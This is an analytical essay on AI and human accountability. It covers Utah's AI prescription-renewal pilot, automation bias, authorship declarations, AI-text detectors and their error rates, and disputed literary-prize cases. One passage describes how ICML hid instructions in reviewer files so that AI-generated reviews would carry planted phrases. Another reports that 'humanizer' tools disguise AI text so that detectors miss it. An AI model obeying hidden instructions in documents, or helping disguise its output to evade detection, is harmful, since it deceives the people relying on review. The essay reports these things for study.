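Utah's Doctronic pilot has three phases. In the first, a licensed practitioner authorises every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions* that this was still the arrangement in July, when the company expected to move soon to fully automated renewals. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objects that human review becomes "episodic rather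 than continuous" in designs like this one.

Utah's agreement with Doctronic provides for a "named prescriber", a human provider who works for the company. The state promises not to discipline her for relying on the AI system, so long as she only lends her name and has no direct contact with the patient. Her name on these renewals therefore no longer means that she made a decision. An engineer who sealed plans on those terms would be breaching her licence.

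Injured patients keep all their usual legal remedies against Doctronic. The company is fully responsible for operating and monitoring the system, and must cover claims against the state offices involved. *Politico* reported at the launch that Doctronic had taken out malpractice insurance covering the AI system itself. An injured patient might therefore be no worse off financially than after a doctor's mistake.

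Insurance pays for harm after it happens, whereas a board can also stop someone from practising. The agreement gives the state a roughly similar power, because the state can end it at any time and for any reason, and Doctronic would then lose its protection. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah was "giving something that is not human a medical license", whatever people chose to call it.

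The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it started. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend it. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because the patient may have developed side effects, started a conflicting drug or stopped benefiting from the medicine. Doctronic's proposal to the state describes the same task as largely routine, and points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient.

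Both descriptions may be accurate, since the board describes what a doctor should do and the company describes what many busy doctors do. If so, an AI system that questions every patient could be more careful than the practice it replaces. The state seems to have found this comparison persuasive. When it considered whether Doctronic should need access to patients' health records, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the benefits with the information prescribers routinely have when they renew. But accepting the comparison also means conceding that a doctor's signature on a renewal often shows little judgement already, and a board could respond by demanding more from doctors.

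The evidence on safety is thin. Doctronic's proposal cites the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its system and a clinician chose the same top diagnosis in 81% of cases and compatible treatment plans in 99.2%. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an old prescription has become unsafe. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctronic had rated none of its system's disagreements with doctors above "minor-to-moderate" risk.

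Objections continued in July, when 11 organisations sent a letter, published by Public Citizen (2026), asking the Federation of State Medical Boards to push its members to oppose such systems until someone had reviewed their legality, safety and accountability. The Food and Drug Administration, however, has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions* (2026).

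The Healthy Technology Act, a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in Congress in January 2025, would permanently allow an AI system to count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. The state concerned would have to authorise the system, and the Food and Drug Administration would have to have approved or cleared it. An AI system could then be named as a prescriber. None of Stephen Thaler's lawsuits won AI the same recognition as an author or, in the United States, as an inventor.

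### Hundreds of approvals a day

A legally required human signature is evidence only if it is genuine. Many state engineering boards have reported more cases of alleged sealing fraud, according to NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026). Some online brokers sell "sealed" plans that carry a real engineer's stolen details or an invented engineer's. A committee proposed defining a seal as a representation that the professional is "in responsible control of the sealed document", but conceded that new wording would not stop fraud. Its chair suggested replacing stamps with bank-style authentication.

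Authentication would prove that the right person signed, but not that she had thought about what she was signing. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, reported that software at Cigna, an American health insurer, flagged claims for its doctors to refuse. Over two months in 2022 the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment and did not deny anyone care, because it took place after treatment. A doctor approved every refusal, though the software was much simpler than today's AI.

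Even a reviewer who takes her time may defer to the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image carried a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

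| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the wrongly labelled images wrong. An experiment with 27 people can't give precise error rates for the profession, and the participants knew that nobody's treatment depended on their answers. Earlier, in *Automation bias* (2012), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt pooled studies of software that advises clinicians and also found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision, by 26% compared with having no software.

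Suppose a doctor signs 300 AI-processed renewals in an eight-hour day, which leaves her 96 seconds for each. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, three of them are mistakes. If she caught errors as often as the very experienced radiologists did, she would miss about 400 in a working year of 250 days. At the inexperienced group's rate, she would miss about 600. These rates come from a different task, and she might do worse, because errors were far more common in the experiment and people tend to miss rare ones.

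Her review still has some value, since without it all 750 mistakes would reach patients. The system might make fewer mistakes than a tired doctor working alone, in which case patients would be safer even if she approved everything. This argument about outcomes supports Utah's approach of testing and insuring the system, but not treating her signature as proof of her judgement.

Automation bias also complicates the evidence from Utah, where Doctronic must report how often its system and the reviewing doctors agree. A high rate of agreement could mean that the system is good or that the doctors are deferring to it. The state could tell these apart if some doctors decided each case before seeing the system's answer, or if it added a few deliberately wrong renewals to the queue and counted how many the doctors rejected.

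## How human contribution is shown: declarations, records and detectors

Utah could test its reviewing doctors with planted errors because it sets the terms of the pilot. A prize jury or journal editor usually has to judge how a finished text was written, using declarations, process evidence or AI detectors.

### What a declaration proves

A declaration proves only that someone made a promise, but it is still useful. A person who signed one can't later claim not to have known the rule, and an institution can punish a false statement without deciding how much AI use is too much.

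It matters who signs an AI declaration. Entrants to the Commonwealth Foundation's prize for unpublished short stories confirm that the work is their own, and shortlisted writers state personally that they used no AI. For the 2027 Caine Prize for African Writing, publishers must make an AI declaration for every story they submit, and shortlisted writers must make one too, according to Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026). At D&AD, a senior person at the advertising agency signs. A publisher or agency often knows only what the writer told it, but it has a reason to ask because it wants to enter again next year.

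Canada's main literary prizes rely largely on publishers to check that a human wrote the book. The Giller Prize and the Writers' Trust both bar AI-written books. Elana Rabinovitch, who runs the Giller, argues in The Canadian Press' *Canada's literary awards say publishers are in best position* (2026) that publishing houses are better placed to tell because they work closely with their authors. An editor who has seen several drafts can ask about a paragraph that doesn't sound like the author. But publishers in turn rely on authors. Coach House Books has its authors affirm by contract that a book contains no AI-generated material, and Alana Wilcox of Coach House told the news agency that there is "no reliable way to police this" (The Canadian Press' *How Canadian publishers are pushing back against AI* (2026)).

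### How often authors disclose

The largest study of disclosure, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), covers 5,114 journals, all in the most-cited quarter of their fields, and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. He and Bu estimated from the papers' wording how much of the writing involved AI. The estimate grew about as fast at journals with a policy as at journals without one.

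They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with writing. The rate rose to 0.43% in early 2025, when roughly 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. Two-thirds of the disclosing papers appeared in journals with a policy, about the share expected if the policies made no difference.

This doesn't mean that 39 authors in 40 broke a rule. Some journals have no policy, and some exempt light language help, which the statistical method can't distinguish from drafting. He and Bu looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements sections, but a few journals collect them in cover letters or submission forms. Many of the policies were new. But the gap is probably too wide for these reasons to explain fully.

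Rates are much higher at some computer science conferences. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found statements about AI use in 40% of the papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, and in 64% of those submitted to ICLR 2026. In some of these statements, the authors only report that they used no AI.

Disclosure statements often leave out what readers want to know. Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer scientists, who consistently expected authors to accept responsibility for AI-assisted work, but 98% of the statements at EMNLP and 77% of those at ICLR did not do so. Respondents cared most about AI that proposed hypotheses or helped to develop theory, while authors mostly disclosed using it to polish prose and edit code. Authors may leave some of this out because, as He and Bu suggest, they fear reviewers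 will doubt their originality.

### Records of the work

Evidence of the writing process is harder to fake than a signed declaration. When the Caine Prize reviewed its 2026 winner, it interviewed the author and analysed the metadata of drafts (Mutsaka, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*, 2026). The Commonwealth Foundation examined drafts, timestamped documents, notes and outlines (Repeating Islands, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026). These records all provide some evidence, but a determined cheat can produce any of them after the fact.

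| Record | What it can show | How someone could produce it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts and notes | How the text changed and which ideas came first | Ask an AI system for an outline and some rougher versions |
| Version history | Whether a passage grew slowly or arrived in one paste | Retype the AI text over several days, or have an AI agent type it |
| Prompt log | What a person asked for and what she received | Leave out the most revealing conversations |
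| Raw camera file | That a camera recorded the image | Photograph an AI-generated picture on a screen |
| Interview | Whether the author can explain her choices | Study the finished work beforehand |

Records are harder to forge when they have to agree with one another. A writer who has invented three drafts must also explain in an interview why a character disappeared between the first and the second. Records held by someone else are also harder to forge. A writer can change the dates on her own laptop, but not on a chapter she emailed to her editor a year ago.

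Unlike the other records, prompt logs mainly help people who admit to using AI. A complete log can show a patent court or a copyright office which ideas came from the human. But an empty log doesn't prove that a novelist used no AI, because the novelist could have used a second account.

Photography has the best records of how a work was made. LCE Group's *AI-Generated Imagery Verification and Authenticity Policy*, written for a photographic competition, treats the camera's unprocessed "RAW" file as primary evidence. Organisers may also check whether the camera model, lens and exposure settings are consistent with each other, and whether the picture fits the rest of the entrant's portfolio. They classify each entry as authentic, indeterminate or likely AI-generated on the balance of probabilities. Entrants who don't supply the original file aren't automatically judged to have used AI, but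 the competition can decline an indeterminate entry.

Asking for RAW files puts much of the burden of proof on the entrant, which is reasonable if photographers know in advance that they should keep them. Writers have no equivalent of a RAW file. Many save each version over the last one, and some write by hand and throw the pages away, so missing drafts are weak evidence against a novelist. A prize that intends to ask for drafts should say so when entries open, so that it doesn't penalise honest writers who didn't keep theirs.

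Metadata needs the same caution. A Montreal publisher dropped an author in October, saying that document metadata showed AI use. It did not specify which metadata, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence was.

### How detectors work

AI detectors judge how closely a text resembles known AI writing, rather than finding a hidden mark in it. The New World's *Did AI just win its first literary award?* describes two common measures. Perplexity is how unpredictable the words are to a language model, and burstiness is how much that unpredictability varies from passage to passage. AI text tends to score low on both. GPTZero relies on these measures, while Pangram and Originality.ai train a classifier on many examples of human and AI writing.

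AI detectors give the user a verdict and a score. A plagiarism checker can show the copied source beside the suspect passage for anyone to compare, but detectors provide no evidence that can be checked this way, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out. An accused writer therefore has nothing specific to rebut.

A detector can wrongly flag human-made work or miss AI-made work. Its false positive rate is the share of human-made works it flags, and its detection rate is the share of AI-made works it flags.

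### What recent tests found

The best commercial detectors now rarely flag unedited human writing. The research group Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages of about 500 words that 99 established writers had published before 2022. It also had three leading AI models write 297 passages from a basic prompt and another 297 imitating a particular author whose work they had been shown.

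| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged (of 495) | Plain AI passages missed (of 297) | Imitations missed (of 297) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPTZero | 0 | 2 | 32 |
| Originality.ai | 19 | 1 | 53 |

Each detector missed between one and five of the 99 imitations of fiction, compared with about a quarter of the imitations of scientific writing. But Originality.ai also wrongly flagged about one in ten human-written stories, which made up 16 of its 19 false flags.

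The choice of detector matters because error rates vary widely. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that an institution first decide how many false positives it can tolerate, then look for a tool that stays under that cap. At a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram passed without losing accuracy. BFI's research brief on the study, also titled *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), reports that open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text.

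These tests mostly compare purely human text with purely AI text, but many real texts are mixtures. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before modern chatbots existed. Neither detector flagged any of them. After an AI model improved the prose of each abstract, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures after the same treatment were 80% and 49%.

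These flags aren't simply mistakes. The AI system was prompted to rewrite the text, not just check its grammar, and it chose many of the words. But the ideas and findings were still the researchers', and most journals would allow the edit if the authors disclosed it. An editor can't tell from a flag whether AI polished the paper or ghostwrote it.

Karr and colleagues also ran the AI-written texts through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI writing, and fewer than 4% were still flagged. An author who openly edits with AI is thus more likely to be flagged than one who submits AI-written text and disguises it.

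Some detectors return a "mixed" verdict, and institutions must decide how to treat it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false positive rates for the plain "AI" label. Counting "mixed" verdicts as well and accepting lower confidence raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold. Detectors also disagree with each other. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero classified as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated.

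### Writers using English as a second language

*Different Time, Different Language* (2026) recounts a 2023 study in which seven detectors wrongly flagged as AI-generated an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by Chinese test-takers, but only 5.1% of essays by American schoolchildren. Perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, explains much of the gap. People writing carefully in a second language tend to use common words and simple patterns, which are easier to predict.

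Newer results depend heavily on which detector is used. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, collected 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English speakers, each paired with a professionally edited version, and ran 13 publicly available detectors on those from before ChatGPT. Four detectors flagged nearly all of them as AI-written, and four flagged less than 1%. The editors' corrections raised one detector's false positive rate from 20% to 27% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. The study had no comparison group of native speakers, so it shows unreliability more than bias against non-native speakers. It also didn't test Pangram or GPTZero.

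By the company's own figures, Pangram's false positive rate is 0.032% on second-language English, against 0.01% overall. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) concludes that carefully built detectors need not be biased against non-native writers. But Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, found that errors by GPTZero and two other tools fell disproportionately on these writers.

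With the best tools, second-language writers probably face little extra risk from the way they write, but they face more from using AI help. Karr and colleagues simulated the case of a researcher who drafts in her own words and has AI smooth the English.

### What a flag is worth

Even a good detector can be wrong about many of the people it accuses. Let p be the share of entries that are AI-made, s the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Out of all entries, the detector correctly flags a share sp and wrongly flags a share f(1 − p). The share of flagged works that are really AI-made is therefore:

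sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The Commonwealth prize drew more than 7,800 entries this year (Commonwealth Foundation, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, 2026). The table assumes 8,000 entries and a detection rate of 95%. Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, reported the 1% false positive rate when it launched its detector, according to HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap*. Pangram claims the 0.01% rate.

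| False positive rate | AI-made entries | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 760 | 72 | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 76 | 79 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 760 | 0.7 | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 76 | 0.8 | 99% |

In the second row, more than half of the accused writers are innocent, even though the detector correctly classifies 99% of human stories. FIDE sets different thresholds for online and over-the-board chess for the same reason.

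People often confuse the false positive rate with the chance that a flagged writer did not use AI. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the blogger veryfineprint took a false positive rate of one in 10,000 to mean that a flagged text has a one in 10,000 chance of being human-written. In the last row of the table that chance is about one in 97, and if nobody had used AI, every flag would be false.

Organisers don't know the share of entries that are AI-made (p). Entrants declared some AI use in 23% of the stories submitted to Japan's Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi award, but that prize allows it. Organisers don't know the detectors' false-positive rate (f) precisely either. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, if 1% of entries were AI-made, there would be about 48 false flags and only 62% of accusations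 would be correct. Confirming a rate of 0.01% would take tens of thousands of human texts of the kind the prize receives.

Institutions can therefore sensibly use a detector to choose which writers to ask for drafts. Asking 155 writers for their notes is a nuisance, but disqualifying all of them would be unfair to 79.

### Consent to scanning

Scanning a story requires sending its full text to the company that runs the detector. The Commonwealth Foundation refuses to do this because its entries are unpublished and scanning would raise "significant concerns surrounding consent and artistic ownership". A writer may reasonably worry that the company will keep the story or train software on it. Wilcox also objects that detectors are themselves AI systems, and she doesn't want to support systems trained on her firm's books.

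The Caine Prize now requires a writer's consent before any scan. This respects the writer, but a refusal may look suspicious even when the reason is privacy. Making consent a condition of entry would avoid this problem but would leave writers no real choice.

A prize that declines to scan entries for AI can't stop others from scanning the winners once it publishes them. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) notes that every winning Commonwealth story since 2012 went through the detector Pangram without the writers' express permission. The organisers then had to investigate after announcing the regional winners, when an accusation does the most damage. Asking shortlisted writers for consent to a scan before the announcement would at least keep a false flag private.

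### Describing what the AI did

Better vocabulary could make declarations more informative. The simplest schemes describe the degree of AI use, as the music industry does when it labels a track AI-assisted or AI-generated. A single label is easy to read but doesn't show which parts of the work AI did. Suppose a researcher has an AI system propose a hypothesis, runs the experiment herself, writes the paper in Korean and has AI translate it into English. AI generated almost all of the paper's English wording, but she did the laboratory work.

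Other schemes list tasks. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, compares several, including the Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Framework, which has headings such as conceptualisation, data analysis and translation. The Korean researcher would fill in two of those three. Mohapatra and Pruthi would sort tasks by whether disclosure should be mandatory, recommended or optional. Their respondents thought that authors should usually disclose an AI-proposed hypothesis, sometimes a translation, and rarely help with formatting references. They also wanted more disclosure of any task when the human did less of it, so a task list works best if it also shows how much of each task the human did.

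Xexéo's own scheme is the most detailed. It records, down to the paragraph, what the AI did, how the passage came about and how it was reviewed. Optional fields cover the author's intent, her degree of control over the process, and whether logs survive. Few authors would complete all this for every paragraph, given how few disclose anything at all. A form that prompts authors for each item, like the one *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) describes, may be more realistic. Xexéo reports that this form made statements more complete without necessarily making authors less comfortable.

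Every scheme depends on the author's honesty and memory. The researcher at the editors' panel who had lost track of about a hundred exchanges could not have made an accurate declaration under any of them. But a list of tasks has an advantage over a single label, because institutions disagree about which kinds of help matter. A copyright examiner could check the Korean researcher's form for the translation, and a patent examiner could check it for the hypothesis.

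## How disputed cases have been decided

In 2026, the organisers of three literary prizes considered accusations of secret AI use. They weighed much the same kinds of evidence (detector scores, drafts, metadata and the author's word) but reached different decisions. At a Japanese web-fiction contest and a machine-learning conference, the organisers instead had to decide how to respond to facts that were fairly clear.

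### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The Commonwealth prize relied on its writers' declarations, and its judges did not use a detector.

On 18 May 2026 Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who studies innovation and AI, posted that an apparently "100% AI generated story" had won the Caribbean regional prize. He meant Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove". According to Kejera, Pangram flagged Nazir's story and those of two other winners as involving at least some AI.

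Much of the other evidence concerned style, with readers objecting to the story's dashes and to sentences built on the pattern "not this, but that". Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* counted about 28 dashes in 3,385 words and asked who gets to decide how many is too many. The magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, asked the chatbot Claude about it, and Claude answered that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". This was weak evidence, because *Granta* couldn't know how often Claude would give the same answer about a human-written story.

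Nazir insisted that he wrote the story and argued that detectors misjudge polished human prose. He also said chronic health conditions prevent him from typing at a desk, so he dictates and does little editing at the keyboard. If so, his files might be hard to interpret, because dictated text can appear in long blocks, as pasted text does. Kevin Jared Hosein, a Trinidadian writer who won the regional prize in 2015, pointed out that Nazir's publicity photograph had been through an AI system and asked why someone willing to do that would stop there. But many people who touch up their photographs still write their own stories.

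The organisers first defended their writers, saying in the Commonwealth Foundation's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) that they had to operate "on the principle of trust". Three days later they promised a full review. Repeating Islands reports that the organisers examined the writers' drafts and notes and concluded that none of the winners had used AI. Nazir became the overall winner six weeks after Mollick's post (Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026)). *Granta* still ended its long partnership with the prize.

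### The Caine Prize

The 2026 entry rules in the Caine Prize's *How to Enter* cover matters such as word counts and self-publishing but do not mention AI, so it was unclear which rule a writer would have broken by using AI.

Simbarashe Kundizeza won a literary award in October for his story "The Blue Fighter". Days later, *The Atlantic* published an article by the journalist Vauhini Vara suggesting that AI had written it. According to Mutsaka, Pangram flagged the whole story as AI-written except an excerpt from another author's poem. *The Atlantic* also told NPR that Pangram classed the stories of all 25 previous winners as entirely human (NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026)).

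The comparison with earlier winners suggests that Pangram doesn't simply mistake African literary fiction for AI writing. But 25 stories are too few to show that such mistakes are rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one human story in 20 would still clear all 25 more than a quarter of the time.

Kundizeza denied using AI. He said that the characters and setting came from his own life and his family's experience of Zimbabwe's economic turmoil.

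The review took a month. An independent digital forensics investigator analysed the metadata of four Word drafts, which recorded up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The reviewers also interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the journal that first published the story, and received documents showing how the story developed between April and June 2025. During those months Kundizeza corresponded at length with the poet who inspired it. According to the Caine Prize's *Press* page, the review found no evidence of generative AI, and the trustees let the award stand.

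The letters to the poet are stronger evidence than the hours recorded in the Word files, because retyping an AI-generated text would produce those hours too. The letters date from more than a year before the accusation, and someone else has a copy. The published findings don't explain why Pangram flagged the story. Kundizeza told NPR that some people still trust Pangram's score over the review.

The organisers, who had lacked a rule on AI, then wrote one for 2027. The Caine Prize's *Enter the Prize* excludes stories generated or translated by AI. According to Entangled Text, AI-generated text remains ineligible even if the writer has edited or rewritten it, but grammar and spelling tools are allowed. The ban on AI translation makes sense for this prize because the translator receives 30% of the money when a translated story wins. Judges will get guidance on raising concerns, and the organisers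 will publish the process for reviewing them.

The prize accepts stories published as early as October 2023, before this policy existed. A writer who openly used AI to redraft a few paragraphs in 2024 broke no rule of the prize at the time but would now be ineligible.

### Thélyson Orélien's novel

*C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die"), a first novel about migration by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien, began as an unsolicited manuscript. It won the Fnac bookshop chain's prize for best novel and was listed for at least five other prizes. Its translation rights sold in more than 20 countries. The Goncourt academy, which awards France's most prestigious literary prize, put it on a longlist of 16.

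In September an anonymous account on X accused Orélien of having AI write nearly all of *C'était ça ou mourir*. An analysis with Pangram followed, and Samuel Fitoussi, a conservative columnist, took up the accusation. Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C'était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026) reports that Pangram's developer had no doubt that the text contained AI writing, but acknowledged that statistical analysis carries some uncertainty.

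The academy removed the novel on 25 September, saying it wanted to protect the prize's integrity and promote literature written by women and men. It said the book was "in all likelihood" very largely the product of AI. The academy's president, Philippe Claudel, later said that all the detectors had given the same result, and also cited revelations of plagiarism (RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026)). Agreement between detectors is weaker evidence than it seems, because they look for similar patterns and a human style that misleads one may well mislead the others.

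Orélien says he used AI only for research and wrote the book himself. He has admitted plagiarising passages in a 2012 short story and a 2013 opinion piece, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec publisher keeps Thélyson Orélien novel on sale amid* (2026). Those admissions are a reason to trust his word less, but they are not evidence that AI wrote the novel.

Thélyson Orélien's Montreal publisher, Les Éditions du Boréal, said on 14 October that it would keep selling his novel. A week later it ended its relationship with him, saying that he had used AI in the writing process after repeatedly assuring it that he hadn't (Ndongo, *Les Éditions du Boréal rompent leurs liens avec Thélyson Orélien*). It based this on traces of AI in the metadata of the novel's files (Fabris, 2026, *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman*). The next day, he still denied using AI (RTL, 2026, *Le livre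 a été écrit par moi*). Most of his foreign deals appear to have collapsed.

The academy asserted that AI had produced most of the book, whereas Boréal found only that AI had been used "in the writing process", which could mean anything from rephrasing a paragraph to generating whole chapters. Traces in a file might show that an AI tool had handled some text without showing how much the tool wrote.

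### AlphaPolis and a machine-learning conference

The web-fiction publisher AlphaPolis cancelled the print edition of its contest winner. It did not need to investigate, because the author was open about using AI. The contest's rules apparently allowed AI use, since AlphaPolis changed them only afterwards. The author therefore had a fair complaint about losing the book deal under rules that didn't apply when they entered. AlphaPolis could answer that a publisher doesn't have to print everything that wins, and that many readers would not knowingly buy the book.

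In March 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected 497 papers because their authors had used AI to review other people's submissions after agreeing not to. The organisers had hidden instructions in the files they sent to reviewers. A human reader would not notice these instructions, but an AI system would be prompted to include particular phrases in its review. When a review contained those phrases, the organisers checked it by hand and then rejected the reviewer's own paper.

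Planted phrases are far stronger evidence than a detector score, because a reviewer can't plausibly explain them as a matter of style. The penalty is easier to criticise, because rejecting a paper can also punish co-authors who never broke an agreement. Planting phrases works only when an institution supplies the material that people feed into the AI system, so a prize for novels can't use this method.

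### Who has to prove what

Entry rules rarely specify who carries the burden of proof, but in practice it moved to the writers as soon as somebody published a detector score. Nazir and Kundizeza kept their prizes after producing records of their work. An honest writer who had thrown away the drafts would have been in a much worse position.

| Decision by | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Foundation | Drafts, notes and outlines | Nazir won the overall prize |
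| Caine Prize | Drafts, metadata, interviews and correspondence | The award stands |
| Goncourt academy | Detectors and earlier plagiarism | Removal from the longlist |
| Boréal | File metadata | End of its relationship with the author |
| AlphaPolis | The author's own account | No print edition or manga |
| ICML | Planted phrases | Rejection of the reviewers' papers |

The standards differed too. The Caine trustees looked for evidence of AI use and found none, while the Goncourt academy acted on likelihood. A lower standard is arguably fair when a book is only on a longlist. A jury may drop a novel because it prefers another, and the author has no right to stay on the list, whereas revoking a prize takes away something the writer has already won. But the academy also told the public that AI had probably written most of the book, which can do as much damage as a revocation.

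People can also disagree about the same evidence because they trust detectors to different degrees. Suppose that 1% of entries are AI-made, that a detector catches 95% of those, and that an honest writer is three times as likely as a cheat to have dated drafts. The detector flags a story, and the writer then produces such drafts.

- If the detector wrongly flags 0.6% of human stories, the chance that the story is AI-made falls from 62% to about 35%.
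- If it wrongly flags only 0.01%, the chance falls from 99% to about 97%.

In the second case, drafts that a cheat could easily invent should hardly change anyone's mind. Records that somebody else has kept, such as letters to a poet, should shift the odds by far more than a factor of three. These percentages can't settle any real case, but they explain how an organiser and a critic can both reason sensibly and reach opposite conclusions.

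None of the literary institutions seems to have offered the writer a formal appeal. The Caine board considers its case closed, which protects the winner. Outside literature, ARIA and D&AD have rules that let the accused respond. A writer whose publisher ends a contract could perhaps sue, but an author dropped from a longlist usually has no contract to enforce.

The institutions' sanctions range from a journal correction or a song's exclusion from one Grammy category to a revoked award or, in chess, a ban of several years. Literary prizes have few options between doing nothing and disqualifying the author, so they have no proportionate way to treat someone who used AI for one page.

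### Two complaints about fairness

All the authors who faced these accusations at the Commonwealth, Caine and Goncourt prizes were nonwhite, according to NPR. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, told NPR she is "not afraid to come out and say it is racism". Kalache (2026), in *Monde du livre*, argues that French institutions sacrificed Orélien to protect their own authority, and that people are too quick to suspect Black intelligence of fraud.

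The bias could come from the detectors or from the people who decide what to scan. The evidence that the best detectors are biased is fairly weak. The 2023 study of essays by Chinese test-takers predates Pangram, and NPR reports that most studies of Pangram have found no false positives on non-native English.

The choice of whose work to scan is more worrying. *The Atlantic* checked every earlier Caine winner, and someone checked every Commonwealth winner since 2012, so critics did not single out one writer within either prize. But both prizes mainly or often honour writers from outside Britain and North America. If people scan only these prizes, most of the writers they suspect will be from outside those regions too.

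On 3 November the Goncourt academy gave its prize to Philippe Jaenada, a white French novelist, who admitted days later that he had used AI while writing and had put one AI-written sentence in the book. Snaije (2026) reports in *In France, the Publishing Industry Endures an Autumn of Discontent* that the reaction was muted compared with the outrage over Orélien. The two cases aren't equivalent, since Jaenada admitted to one sentence, while Orélien's accusers allege that AI wrote most of a novel. But people in French literary circles had already asked why nobody ran the other authors' books through Pangram, and Jaenada's admission gives them more reason to ask.

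Lina Abushouk, quoted in Global Voices, offers another explanation. Language models reproduce the most probable version of a genre, and she argues that publishers and juries have long rewarded a formula for "authentic" postcolonial prose, with dense atmosphere and images of poverty and endurance. A writer who has learned that formula could produce prose that resembles AI output without using AI. This is plausible, but Pangram's results for the 25 earlier Caine winners are some evidence against it, since some of those winners presumably wrote in the same tradition.

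The opposite complaint is that prizes that trust everyone are unfair to honest entrants. If any Commonwealth winner secretly used AI, a writer who kept the promise not to lost a place as a result. Hosein was livid that the foundation stood behind Nazir. Literary Hub's *Everyone is an AI Cop Now* mocks the hunt for suspicious phrases but still calls on the organisers to answer for the lapse and adopt an AI policy.

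This complaint is easy to underrate because an undetected cheat takes a little from each of thousands of people who never learn of it, while a false accusation falls on one identifiable person. The falsely accused person still suffers much more than any one of those thousands, which is a good reason to demand strong evidence before punishing anyone, but not a reason to avoid investigating.

Very strict rules don't solve the problem either. The Brooklyn Caribbean Literary Festival, where Hosein is a judge, bars entrants from using language models to generate, edit, revise, summarise "or otherwise assist" with a submission. Global Voices calls this a bit idealistic, since ordinary web searches now return AI summaries. Honest writers may break such a rule without noticing, and it won't stop people who are willing to lie on the form.

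A prize could largely address both complaints by asking every finalist for drafts and a short interview before announcing anyone. Nobody would then face scrutiny because of a name, a nationality or a stranger's post, and runners-up would know that someone had checked the winner. The Commonwealth and Caine prizes both made similar checks in 2026, but only after the accusations were public. With five regional winners to check, the Commonwealth Foundation could probably have done so cheaply in advance.

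## Credit and blame do not follow the same rule

A novelist who lets AI write her book can lose a prize for it, but she is still responsible if the book libels somebody. Other institutions follow much the same pattern, denying people credit for what AI produced while holding them responsible for it. The U.S. Copyright Office gives users no rights in images Midjourney generated for them, and the Recording Academy gives nobody a Grammy for an AI-generated melody. Medical journals hold authors responsible for everything an AI system wrote for them. Under a single ethics opinion, American lawyers can't charge clients for the hours AI saves, but they are responsible for any court case it makes up.

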